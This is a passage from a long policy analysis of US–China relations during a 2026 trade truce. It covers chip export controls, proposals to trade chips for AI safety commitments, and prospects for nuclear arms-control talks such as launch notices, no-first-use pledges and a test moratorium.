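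The rule Washington issued just before the Shenzhen summit went in the opposite direction. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres anywhere that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the National Security Council and Bessent's Treasury, so the official who negotiates the truce was also involved in the new controls.

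Trade truces and economic derisking do not limit warheads, AI models or pathogens. US export controls on chips come closest, because they restrict the compute that Chinese companies can use to train models. But these controls are unilateral, do not restrict American models, and weaken with each sale that Washington approves.

### Weapons and AI during the truce

New START expired in the fourth month after the Busan meeting, and nothing had replaced it by early December 2026. In the roughly thirteen months between the meeting and that date, China added about 50 warheads if it kept to its average pace since 2019. The years since 2019 include both the trade deal of January 2020 and the tariff war of 2025, and nothing in the published estimates suggests that the build-up slowed when trade relations improved.

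AI spending rose much faster. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $91 billion on capital investments in 2025 and told investors in February 2026 to expect $175 billion to $185 billion that year, mostly for servers and data centres. In May, TSMC reported record revenues from AI chips. McGuire estimates that AI models double in capability every four months. At that rate, they would have become about nine times as capable during the truce, though there is no agreed unit of capability.

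These dates show that a year of calmer trade is compatible with rapid growth in both arsenals and AI, which is a serious problem for anyone who expects trade to replace arms control. They don't show that the truce caused any of the growth. China began digging its missile silos in 2020, and American companies would have built data centres even without a trade deal.

### The case against relying on trade

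Critics argue that a truce could leave the two countries better armed and less dependent on each other, with no agreed limits on weapons, though different writers emphasise different steps in the argument. A truce suspends tariffs and export controls without abolishing them, so each government can bring them back at short notice. On this account, both use the time to build weapons and find new suppliers. As they succeed, each has less to lose from a break, and fear of economic ruin becomes a weaker reason to avoid war. Meanwhile, officials hold back security measures to protect the truce.

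William Reinsch, a trade specialist, takes the slogan "strategic stability" to mean "don't rock the boat" in CSIS's *A Summit of Equals*, and thinks both governments are buying time. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, told Reuters that Xi's aim was to keep talking and "keep dragging things out".

In December 2025 the Trump administration also paused plans for sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that may have exposed nearly every American's phone data, because officials feared the sanctions would endanger the trade deal. RANE (2025), a risk consultancy, notes that the Commerce Department similarly delayed new restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei before the trade deal of Trump's first term. The November chip rule shows that this restraint has limits. But the Salt Typhoon pause is troubling because the hacking was an ongoing security threat of the kind that détente ought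 to reduce.

Trade measures are also a clumsy way to influence the people who build dangerous technology. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that a decade of tariffs and export controls failed to discipline American companies in China because their commercial ties were too entrenched. It counts only about two dozen frontier AI laboratories across the two countries. Rules for those laboratories would apply to far fewer organizations than a tariff does, although someone would still have to write the rules and check compliance.

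### What research on trade and war suggests

Scholars have studied the step about the cost of conflict the most. In *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997), John Oneal and Bruce Russett compared pairs of countries from 1950 to 1985 and found that pairs whose trade was large relative to their economies had fewer military disputes. If this result applies to the United States and China, cutting trade between them would make conflict more likely.

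*Make Trade Not War?*, a 2008 paper by the economists Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig, comes closer to the critics' worry. It used data on conflicts from 1950 to 2000 and found that trade between two countries made war between them less likely, but trade with other countries made it more likely, because a country with many partners loses less by fighting one of them. Finding other partners is what Sullivan meant by "diversifying".

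Katherine Barbieri (1996), by contrast, found that between 1870 and 1938 very extensive trade ties went with more military disputes, while low to moderate ties went with fewer. It is also hard to tell whether trade prevents conflict, because countries that expect to fight may stop trading beforehand. And the statistics include few pairs of nuclear-armed rivals, whose leaders have far more to fear from war than the loss of exports.

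Dale Copeland (2015) argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* that dependence encourages peace when leaders expect trade to continue and war when they expect to lose it, which fits both sets of findings. Japan depended on the United States for most of its oil in 1941. After Washington cut off the supply that summer, Japanese leaders decided to seize oil in Southeast Asia before their stocks ran out, and attacked Pearl Harbor as part of the same plan.

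On this view, the effect of derisking depends on which goods each side buys less of and what it expects to happen next. A missing rare-earth magnet can stop a factory worth thousands of times as much. If the United States finds other sources of rare earths, it loses one reason to panic in a crisis, but also one reason to avoid the crisis. Most ordinary trade would survive such a change, so a war would still be very costly.

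The worry is more serious for Taiwan's chips. Aidan Powers-Riggs, a China analyst writing for DigiChina, calls Taiwan's economic success its best defence against political marginalisation, because any attempt to settle its fate without its consent could destabilise the world economy. If China learns to make its own advanced chips and the United States moves production home, both would lose less from a war over the island. Derisking would then remove an obstacle to the conflict that Ferguson fears most. A truce renewed two months at a time also does little to improve the long-term expectations that Copeland considers decisive.

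### The case for economic calm

Supporters can argue that trade makes talks about weapons possible, without having to show that it limits weapons. David Shambaugh, a political scientist, saw value in the May summit even without detailed agreements, and expected more regular contact between the two governments, including their defence officials. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed, thinks starting with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, can build trust for harder subjects. Shultz's grain deal with Moscow in 1983 is an encouraging precedent.

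The truce has produced some results of this kind. American and Chinese officials held their first AI exchange under Trump during trade consultations, and the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers discussed nuclear arms together while the truce was in force. Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) said the leaders' meeting might be either a turning point or "a quickly forgotten photo op". Neither conversation would have been easy with tariffs above 100%, so this part of the defence is convincing. But calm can give governments an opportunity to negotiate without giving them a reason to, and a government content with the truce may see no need to risk it by bringing up missiles.

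Defenders of derisking also argue that secure supplies weaken economic threats. If a country gets 98% of a metal from a rival and keeps no stocks, the rival can shut the country's factories almost immediately by cutting off exports. If the country instead buys half elsewhere and stores six months' normal use, a cut-off removes half its supply and the stocks cover the gap for a year. Its government can then negotiate over AI or warheads without worrying that the rival will shut its car plants.

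Security through derisking takes time to build. Paul Triolo, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, rejects the idea that the United States can end its rare-earth dependence quickly and painlessly, and thinks both governments have overused their control of supply chains. As the United States becomes less dependent on Chinese rare earths, China also has less to offer in exchange for limits on missile defence or AI, so it might prefer to negotiate before its advantage fades.

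### Chips for safety

A "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would loosen chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, would directly link trade and arms control bargaining. Singer opposes such a deal and notes that the United States already rejected one in 2024.

McGuire gives the fullest reasons for keeping export controls out of the talks. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get technology. He estimates that Chinese companies will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American ones in 2026, so they depend heavily on American chips. In his view, tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to between 18 and 24, whereas looser ones would help China catch up in return for promises that nobody could verify. He adds that Washington and Moscow never helped each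 other's nuclear weapons programmes. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, are more favourable to talks but would also exclude export controls, so that the two sides can concentrate on shared technical risks.

In a related argument reported by Domino Theory, Anthropic says that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will feel more pressure to release products before making them safe. A chips-for-safety deal could therefore weaken safety even if China kept its promises, unless those promises also slowed the race.

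Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations who supported the controls in 2023, now thinks the trade is worth considering. He told The Wire China that the controls had left China only six months behind. He mainly fears that criminals or terrorists will use a powerful open-weight model, and neither government wants that to happen. He would have both governments review models before release and stop companies from publishing the weights of dangerous ones. He argues that other countries would have to follow because none can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology. He would offer to loosen the controls in exchange for a deal, but would not drop them unilaterally.

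Mallaby bases his view of Chinese attitudes on about 30 conversations during an eight-day book tour, and he acknowledges that they prove little. His translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except going faster.

Much of the disagreement is about how much the controls hurt China. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that they hurt less than their supporters think, because smugglers get around them and Chinese developers have learned to do more with less computing power. If so, Beijing has little reason to make concessions to get them removed. If McGuire is right, Beijing would concede a good deal, but Washington would have to give up something it badly needs. A bargain therefore makes sense mainly if the controls matter more to Beijing than to Washington. They might, because the Chinese see them as an act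 of aggression, as Mallaby points out, and lifting some could have political value beyond the chips themselves.

The H200 episode is a discouraging test, because Beijing held up purchases of good chips that Washington had offered with no safety conditions. China has shown more interest in making its own. According to ABC17 News, it wanted the United States in 2025 to ease controls on a critical component of AI chips. Easing them would speed up the independence that the controls are meant to delay.

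Trading chips for safety promises is also risky because Washington can't take back the chips if Beijing later breaks its promises. Rented computing power in data centres outside China would be safer to trade, because the owner could switch off access if China broke the deal. The November rule restricts this access, so American negotiators could offer licences for it in small amounts, each in return for a safety measure China had already carried out.

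## Getting both governments to the table

The United States and China cannot trade concessions on chips, warheads or anything else until both send officials with the authority to bargain. Under President Biden, they met on nuclear arms control in November 2023 and on AI in May 2024, but neither meeting led to a follow-up.

### The nuclear talks of November 2023

American and Chinese arms control officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023, nine days before Biden and Xi met in California. These were the first such talks in nearly five years, according to *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* (Feng, 2026). The Americans asked China to say more about its nuclear build-up and suggested ways to reduce the risk of war. In May 2024 Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's senior arms control official, said Beijing had not responded to the suggestions. That July China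 suspended the talks, saying that American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere".

China had been stalling for months before it gave American arms sales to Taiwan as the reason. The sales may have been the real objection or a pretext. If they were the real objection, a pause in sales ought to bring Chinese negotiators back.

Trump has since provided a rough test of whether restraint over Taiwan can lead to arms control. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that in May 2026 he said he was holding an arms package for Taiwan "in abeyance" and called it "a very good negotiating chip". The package, worth $12 billion to $14 billion and made up mainly of air- and missile-defence interceptors, still did not have his approval in mid-November. In those six months Beijing agreed to the SI Dialogue and signed the Shenzhen declaration,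 but accepted no limit on any weapon. Trump's restraint may have helped bring about the meetings. Its failure to produce arms control is weak evidence, though, because there's no public sign that he asked for a nuclear concession in return.

Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Schifrin and Warsi in *Trump and Xi pledge strategic stability but key questions remain unanswered* that unless Washington accommodated Beijing on Taiwan, "you are not going to have a real strategic stability". He also thought the sale would make Xi's September visit very difficult. Wu does not speak for the government, but his warning fits what the foreign ministry did in 2024.

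Accepting this linkage would be a major concession by Washington. President Reagan assured Taiwan in 1982 that the United States would not discuss arms sales to the island with Beijing, but Trump has now openly discussed them. Interceptors would help Taiwan withstand a missile attack, so withholding them to secure talks would weaken its defences. If Washington rejects the linkage, it should expect Beijing to break off talks after each big sale.

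The two governments could also agree at the start that their experts will keep meeting when the governments quarrel. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. Reagan still sent his negotiators back to the missile talks in Geneva within days. Feng considers Beijing's refusal to keep disputes separate like this a classic diplomatic tactic. But Beijing does make exceptions, such as agreeing to the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons only four months after it suspended the nuclear talks.

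### The AI talks of May 2024

The AI meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024 went wrong because the two delegations had come to discuss different things. American technical experts described the risks they thought both countries shared, while Chinese diplomats complained about export controls on chips. McGuire takes this as evidence that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get American technology. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser McGuire served under, judges the meeting less harshly in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). He admits that it produced no significant results, but says the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work.

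Friends in the Biden administration had told Mallaby that China had little interest in such talks. But he told The Wire China that researchers and people at technology companies raised AI safety without prompting on his book tour. The Geneva failure may reflect whom Beijing sent as much as what Chinese experts think. American officials could easily check this by proposing an agenda in advance of the next SI Dialogue session and asking Beijing to bring people who test models. If Beijing sent diplomats to talk about chips again, McGuire's reading would look much stronger.

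Sullivan says the Lima statement, a single sentence, took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing required Beijing to depart from Moscow's position. McGuire calls the statement sensible but doubts that it can serve as a model, because he thinks nuclear launch is the only military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up. At the pace of the Lima talks, Trump's officials could negotiate about two more such statements before he leaves office in January 2029.

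### China's conditions

*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, published by the State Council Information Office in November 2025, is China's first white paper on arms control in 20 years. It refers throughout to "a certain country", plainly the United States, and makes clear why Beijing avoids nuclear negotiations.

The paper calls on the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals to keep making "drastic and substantive reductions" that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding. It says other nuclear powers should join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe". It doesn't specify how deep the cuts must be, which leaves Beijing free to decide when to join. The Standard's *China says trilateral nuclear disarmament talks with US Russia unreasonable* reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called it "unreasonable and unrealistic"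 to ask China to join talks with the United States and Russia. China's arsenal is smaller than theirs, but this becomes a weaker reason to stay out as China adds warheads.

China also defends its secrecy. The white paper argues that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most at present, and calls the no-first-use pledge the most practical form of such openness. Its account of China's nuclear policy gives no warhead numbers.

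This is partly an excuse, but a small force does have more to lose from openness. Suppose an American first strike could destroy nine-tenths of the missiles it could locate. If China had 100 missiles and Washington knew where they all were, 10 would survive. If 20 were hidden, those 20 would survive along with 8 of the other 80, making 28. A missile defense that could stop 15 missiles could stop all 10 survivors but not all 28. A country with 1,000 missiles could reveal the position of every one and still have 100 left after such a strike.

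American officials can fairly answer that nobody can verify intentions. China also says in the white paper that it is improving its early warning and "rapid response". Those abilities would help it fire its missiles before incoming warheads landed, which would make a false alarm more dangerous. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thinks China was never likely to disclose its arsenal in detail.

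Beijing also distrusts deals with a stronger power. The white paper criticizes Washington for leaving the ABM and INF treaties, and calls it hypocritical to create crises while asking others to reduce nuclear risks. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Some of them believe concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

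China wants any talks to cover more than warheads. Its white paper demands that Washington stop developing Golden Dome and placing medium-range missiles in Asia. Asia Times explains that long-range conventional weapons can now destroy hardened targets that once required a nuclear weapon, so a first strike backed by a missile shield would not have to use nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment concluded in 2020 that an agreement on nuclear weapons alone was unlikely to satisfy China, and such an agreement has become even less likely to do so since Trump announced Golden Dome.

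The white paper leaves some openings. Beijing seems willing to accept measures that neither reveal nor limit its forces. China has an agreement with Russia to give notice of missile launches, and it warned some other countries before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. In 1998 China and the United States agreed not to target their nuclear weapons at each other, and China has proposed a no-first-use treaty since 1994.

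The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's Shenzhen statement left out the demand that deep cuts come first, but analysts have not treated the omission as a breakthrough. In the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi-Putin Trilateral* (2026), Bonnie Glaser still considers nuclear reductions unlikely but thinks a dialogue on reducing risks is achievable. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China has less reason than the United States and Russia to accept limits because its arsenal is much smaller. A formal Chinese paper on disarmament that left out the demand would be stronger evidence of a change.

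### What holds Washington back

Trump's missile shield, Golden Dome, is the most obvious American obstacle. Xi and Putin condemned it in a joint statement a week after Trump's visit to Beijing, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026). Averre reports in *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (2026) that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, expects both China and Russia to raise it in any future negotiation.

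American participants in the unofficial talks of July 2025 thought the shield was unlikely to be working before Trump's term ends, according to Peach. Washington could therefore limit it now without losing a working defence, but Trump would have to give up one of his best-known projects. Waiting also has a drawback. Because silos take years to build, Chinese planners will size their force for the shield they expect in the 2030s.

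The United States is also overhauling its entire nuclear arsenal, including command systems and the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry the weapons, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026). American officials justify this by pointing to China's new silos, which Chinese officials justify by pointing to American modernisation. In the 2025 talks, the Chinese participants said that people in China now see the existing arsenal as too small even for "minimum" deterrence. On that view, Beijing can build more weapons and still keep its promise to hold only the minimum.

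Zhao (2026) argues in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* that widening gaps in perception increasingly drive the nuclear relationship, more than deliberate design on either side. If so, the two governments could usefully explain their fears to each other before they agree to any limits, and doing so wouldn't require much trust.

In AI, American officials mainly fear losing their lead. McGuire argues that both governments see leadership in AI as existential, so reducing the risks will always come second. He also accuses Beijing of an aggressive campaign to steal American technology, partly through "distillation", which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. In September 2026 three American security agencies made the same charge against six Chinese companies, The Next Web reported. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to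 Reuters. The charge makes it harder for American officials to discuss how they test and protect their models, because they worry that the details would help the companies they accuse.

Chinese officials also have to work out what Washington wants. The Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Trump was seeking a pact to cap each country's warheads and said Xi had given him "a very positive response". The Chinese foreign minister's statement on the visit didn't mention nuclear arms control. Two weeks earlier Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, had said the United States had sent Russia and China detailed proposals on openness, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Diplomatic sources told Davenport they couldn't confirm a written proposal existed.

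By November Trump was speaking of "denuclearization" again, but conceded that it was hard for any country to give up its weapons. These positions could be stages of one plan, but nobody has published such a plan. Gottemoeller says Trump's hatred of nuclear weapons has been clear since the 1980s. He may well be sincere, but Chinese negotiators need a specific proposal to respond to.

### Pressure or reassurance

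McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's attitude to limits on AI. Washington could loosen its chip controls, let China catch up and hope that it behaves well. It could tighten the controls and widen its lead. Or it could wait for an AI version of the Cuban missile crisis to frighten Beijing into cooperating. McGuire chooses the second, but would still hold talks about safety alone. He expects that Beijing would eventually conclude that it couldn't catch up, and would then welcome even modest limits on American AI. He also expects it to keep its side of the deal, for fear that superior American models could detect cheating.

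The alternative is to make Beijing feel safer. One government takes a limited, visible step, invites a matching step, and stops if none comes. President Kennedy did this in June 1963, when he said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not. The test ban treaty followed in August.

Supporters of this approach have mostly focused on nuclear weapons. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* argues that China may be more willing to discuss nuclear risks now that it is more confident its arsenal could survive a first strike, but that progress will also require accommodations from the Trump administration. The Carnegie Endowment suggested in 2020 that Washington offer to discuss missile defences and nuclear forces together to show it was sincere.

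Bunn (2025), in *US China 1st Nuclear Steps*, suggests wording for a joint statement that nuclear war would devastate both countries. The statement would effectively acknowledge *mutual vulnerability*, meaning that neither country can escape the other's retaliation. It would not require Washington to give up any weapons, but it could unsettle Japan and other allies, who rely on American willingness to risk nuclear war on their behalf.

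The two strategies predict different things. The table extends McGuire's reasoning from AI to missile defence, which he does not discuss in these terms.

| If Washington... | Pressure predicts that Beijing... | Reassurance predicts that Beijing... |
|---|---|---|
| tightens chip controls and lengthens its AI lead | eventually asks for limits and keeps them | races harder and trusts talks less |
| offers to limit missile defence | accepts the offer and keeps building | slows its nuclear build-up or agrees to discuss it |
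| changes nothing | keeps talking while it tries to catch up | keeps adding warheads to protect itself |

The nuclear record weakens the case for the pressure strategy. The United States has had far more nuclear weapons than China for more than sixty years, and Beijing has never responded by asking for limits. It accepted a small force for decades and then started building silos. Zhang finds that since the 1960s the size and shape of the force have depended on whom Chinese leaders saw as their main adversary, so a more threatening United States should produce a larger Chinese arsenal. McGuire could reply that China wants to win in AI but was never trying to win a nuclear race.

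The last step of his plan is a harder problem, because by his own rule a country that leads in a vital technology doesn't give up its advantage. If the United States were further ahead, it would have even less reason to accept limits than it does now, and Beijing would know this. The plan also takes time. If dangerous models arrive before China stops trying to catch up, the two countries will face them without an agreement.

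Reassurance also has a mixed record. The ABM Treaty restricted American missile defences for thirty years, and China's arsenal stayed small throughout. But it also stayed small for well over a decade after the United States left the treaty in 2002, so the link between American defences and the number of Chinese warheads is weak. Beijing can also accept a concession and give nothing back, as it may have done with the delayed arms for Taiwan. The United States should therefore state in any offer which Chinese step it expects in return and when the offer will lapse.

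On nuclear weapons, the case for reassurance is stronger than the case for pressure, because reassurance addresses China's stated fears and Washington could reverse most of the early steps. On AI, there is little evidence for either strategy. Washington may not be able to combine pressure on chips with restraint on missile defence, because Beijing is unlikely to treat them as separate policies. In the white paper's opening section, Beijing criticises American nuclear forces, missile defence and the "small yard" of export controls together.

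### Two-way or three-way

Trump wants China and Russia in the same nuclear agreement, and American planners have reason to agree. If all three countries accepted a ceiling of 1,000 warheads each, the United States would face 2,000 warheads held by two countries that do not target each other. According to Averre, the Pentagon's 2026 defence strategy warns that America's adversaries could act together in several regions at once.

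China and Russia dislike the idea for different reasons. China objects because it has far fewer warheads than the other two countries. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired Russian general who worked on treaties for the defence ministry, told Averre that arms control should be between equals, and that if China joined, Britain, France, India and Pakistan should too. But he also objected to giving Britain access to Russia's entire arsenal in exchange for a look at Britain's few nuclear submarines. Russia has also tied progress on nuclear risks to a change in American support for Ukraine, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

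Gottemoeller suggests a broad framework that would commit the United States, Russia and China to pursue disarmament talks but set no ceilings or timetable. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants separate US–Russian and US–Chinese dialogues. Washington could do both. A short three-way text would give the work authority, and bilateral talks would carry it out. Officials have already tried this on a small scale. In February 2026 an American delegation in Geneva met the Russians one day and was due to meet the Chinese the next, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Delegation to Meet Chinese Counterparts in Geneva* (2026).

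AI talks should start with only the United States and China, because Russia doesn't build frontier models. Russia would probably still have some influence, as it did over the Lima statement, so American negotiators shouldn't assume that a subject concerns only two countries just because Russia isn't at the talks.

### Who leads, and what comes first

China's foreign ministry led the Chinese side in both failed attempts to open a dialogue. The ministry can explain Chinese policy, but the white paper places the nuclear forces under the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Diplomats alone can't say how Chinese commanders would respond to a warning of attack. Participants in the 2025 unofficial talks therefore wanted more contact between the two militaries.

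In 2026 Bessent and He Lifeng took the lead on AI through their trade talks. Both have direct access to their presidents, but they can also offer concessions on tariffs and export licences. They will be tempted to trade these for safety promises, the outcome McGuire most wants to avoid. A reasonable division of work would leave Bessent and He in charge of the schedule and have people who test models discuss testing.

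If the two governments hold separate talks on each technology, a failure in one is less likely to end the others. But the nuclear talks would have to cover missile defence, and probably long-range conventional weapons, as well as warheads, because these worry Beijing more than warheads do. The AI talks may need a different approach. MacCarthy and Schonander criticise McGuire for treating a dialogue on AI risks as if it were a negotiation over limits. Officials can compare tests for dangerous abilities without first deciding who may build what.

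Zhang (2026), in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen*, recommended that the presidents agree on principles and then direct experts to begin negotiating. Beijing prefers to start with principles, and the presidents set out a few in Shenzhen, but they named no experts. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) more concretely proposes that one government share its analysis of how a particular military system, perhaps one that uses AI, might lead to nuclear escalation. The other would comment on the analysis or correct it.

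A discussion of what each side fears in the other's weapons programmes looks like the best first meeting on offer. China wouldn't have to reveal how many warheads it has, and the United States wouldn't have to limit anything. American officials could explain which features of China's new silos alarm them, and Chinese officials could explain which parts of Golden Dome they think could help a first strike. Each side would probably hold back its most sensitive judgements, but it would learn which of its own programmes the other takes most seriously.

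### Treaty or executive agreement

A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 take part. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so any treaty with China would need votes from both. The Senate approved New START by 71 to 26 in December 2010, after President Obama promised more than $80 billion to modernise the nuclear weapons complex. In 1999 it rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, with 48 votes in favour. American negotiators therefore have to win over senators as well as Beijing, and senators may want in return the same modernisation that Beijing wants the United States to restrain.

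The president can make an *executive agreement* without the Senate, which is enough for a hotline, launch notices or a schedule of talks, but not for a cap on warheads. A 1961 law bars the president from committing the country to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way except by treaty or with authority from Congress. Nixon went to Congress for the SALT I Interim Agreement, and both houses approved it by ordinary majority votes. Congress also asked that any later treaty not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union.

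The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 might not apply to limits on AI, because a commercial model isn't obviously an armament. But private companies build the American models, and the president can't bind them just by signing an agreement with Xi. The United States would probably need a new law to enforce a cap on training compute, so American negotiators should find out what Congress would pass before they offer a cap.

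Xi has no comparable problem, because China's legislature is very unlikely to reject something he has signed. He worries about whether the next American president will keep the bargain. Trump abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Obama never submitted to the Senate as a treaty, but later presidents also left the ABM and INF treaties, which the Senate had approved. Ratification makes withdrawal more embarrassing but doesn't prevent it. A better safeguard for Beijing would be an exchange in small stages, so that neither side is badly exposed if the other leaves.

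### Signs that talks are failing

Most talks look unproductive for long periods, so a lack of results in the first year says little. These are more worrying:

1. The delegations don't match. If one government sends engineers and the other sends diplomats, as in Geneva, they haven't agreed on what the meeting is about.

2. Written proposals get no written reply. China's silence after November 2023 was a better warning than its later statement on Taiwan, and it came sooner.

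3. One side demands payment for the next meeting. Paying for a limit is ordinary bargaining. Feng accuses Beijing of charging for conversation, using the promise of talks and the threat to leave them to win changes in American policy.

4. A quarrel stops the talks and nobody sets a new date. Postponement is common in diplomacy, but an open-ended suspension gives officials no reason to keep preparing.

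5. Activity follows the political calendar. Xi wants calm before the Communist Party congress in autumn 2027, by Feng's account, and Trump wants a historic agreement. If officials meet only in the weeks before a summit, the talks are probably there to serve the summit.

A failing dialogue may still be worth attending. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, values AI talks for the "visibility" they give into what China is doing and where it is struggling. Chinese officials can learn the same things about the United States. But Chu also mentioned learning about China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. If Beijing suspects that this is the purpose of the talks, it will send people who know very little.

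## Negotiating nuclear limits

Once each side has said what it fears, the talks will need proposals. At least seven are available on nuclear weapons. The easiest would have each government give notice of its missile tests, and the hardest would cap its warheads and let foreign inspectors count them.

### Launch notices

A 1988 agreement between Washington and Moscow requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of a missile launch, including the planned date, the launch area and the expected impact area. It does not limit weapons. Participants in the unofficial US–China talks of July 2025 suggested launch notices, according to Peach. In Asia Times, Dan Plesch and Manuel Galileo call them the most obvious place to start. The need is growing because China now tests missiles over the ocean more often. Perry World House counts three Chinese missile tests in the Pacific, one in the 1980s,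 one in 2024 and one in July 2026.

Washington has little reason to refuse a missile launch notification agreement with Beijing. By the Pentagon's account, Beijing has shown no interest in one, although it already has such an agreement with Moscow. Drafting would also be awkward because China fires most of its test missiles over its own deserts, while American ones cross the Pacific. An agreement covering only launches over the ocean would give Beijing notice of nearly every American test but give Washington notice of very few Chinese ones. A useful agreement would also cover launches over land, which Beijing might find intrusive.

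An agreement to announce missile launches would be easy to verify. Early-warning satellites can detect the heat of a large missile as it takes off, so an unannounced launch would be obvious within minutes.

### Keeping out of each other's command systems

Plesch and Galileo also suggest an understanding that neither country will interfere with the other's nuclear command and control, "even by non-nuclear means". Command and control includes the radars, satellites and communications that leaders use to learn of an attack and order a response. If Chinese leaders lost contact with their missile units during a fight over Taiwan, they might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming and fire while they still could. Neither government appears to have offered such a pledge.

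Commanders on both sides have reasons to dislike a pledge not to interfere with each other's nuclear command and warning systems. China's Rocket Force operates both conventional and nuclear missiles, and the two may share communications. An American admiral would not want to promise to leave alone the network that directs missiles at American ships. Chinese officers probably feel the same about American warning satellites, which also help defend ships and bases against conventional missiles.

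It would also be very hard to check. A spy and a saboteur break into a computer network in much the same way, and the victim can't easily tell which one it has found. The two governments could name a few systems as off limits, but then each would be telling the other which systems matter most. (Whether AI should have any part in these systems is a subject for the AI talks.)

### No first use

China's main proposal is a no-first-use agreement among the nuclear powers, which it has repeatedly put forward in papers for Non-Proliferation Treaty meetings. It prefers this to the three-way talks that Trump wants, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026). China and Russia exchanged a no-first-use pledge in 1994. Such a pledge limits when a government may use its nuclear weapons but does not require it to give any up.

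The Biden administration considered a no-first-use policy in its 2022 review of nuclear strategy but rejected it as too risky, because rivals' non-nuclear weapons could do enormous damage to the United States and its allies. American sceptics also doubt that China would keep its promise if it were losing a war. Beijing has proposed a no-first-use pledge but would gain less from it than it implies. A pledge about nuclear weapons would not stop the United States from attacking Chinese silos with conventional missiles, a threat Chinese planners take seriously.

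Inspectors can't verify a country's intentions, but the way it stores its weapons is some evidence of them. A government that keeps its warheads away from its missiles can't launch a large surprise attack without first moving the warheads, and other countries might notice. China stores about 95% of its warheads this way, which makes its no-first-use pledge more believable than a promise alone. The pledge will become less believable if China puts warheads on the missiles in its new silos and prepares to fire them on warning of an attack.

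### A test moratorium

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992, and China last openly did so in 1996. Both signed the 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids every nuclear explosion, however small, but neither has ratified it. The treaty can't enter into force until they and seven other countries ratify it. For now, each country's voluntary moratorium is the main restraint on its testing.

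China has urged the five recognised nuclear powers to renew their commitment to a moratorium on nuclear testing. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wants them to reaffirm the test-ban treaty and add voluntary technical measures to detect very small tests. In principle the bargain favours the United States, which has data from more than 1,000 tests, compared with China's 45. American officials object that China is already cheating.

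In Geneva on 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, accused China of conducting a "yield producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020 and of preparing for tests with yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT (Conference on Disarmament, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026). American officials have since put the yield of the 2020 explosion at 10 tons, compared with roughly 15,000 tons for the Hiroshima bomb. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, writes that Washington had never before directly accused Beijing of violating the treaty.

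DiNanno said China had hidden its tests by *decoupling*, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, which reports that the best result on record, in a salt dome, cut the apparent yield by a factor of 70. In hard rock like that at Lop Nur, China's old test site, the factor would be 20 to 40, so a 400-ton explosion there could look like one of 10 to 20 tons. According to the study, a tester couldn't be sure beforehand how much the cavity would muffle the blast.

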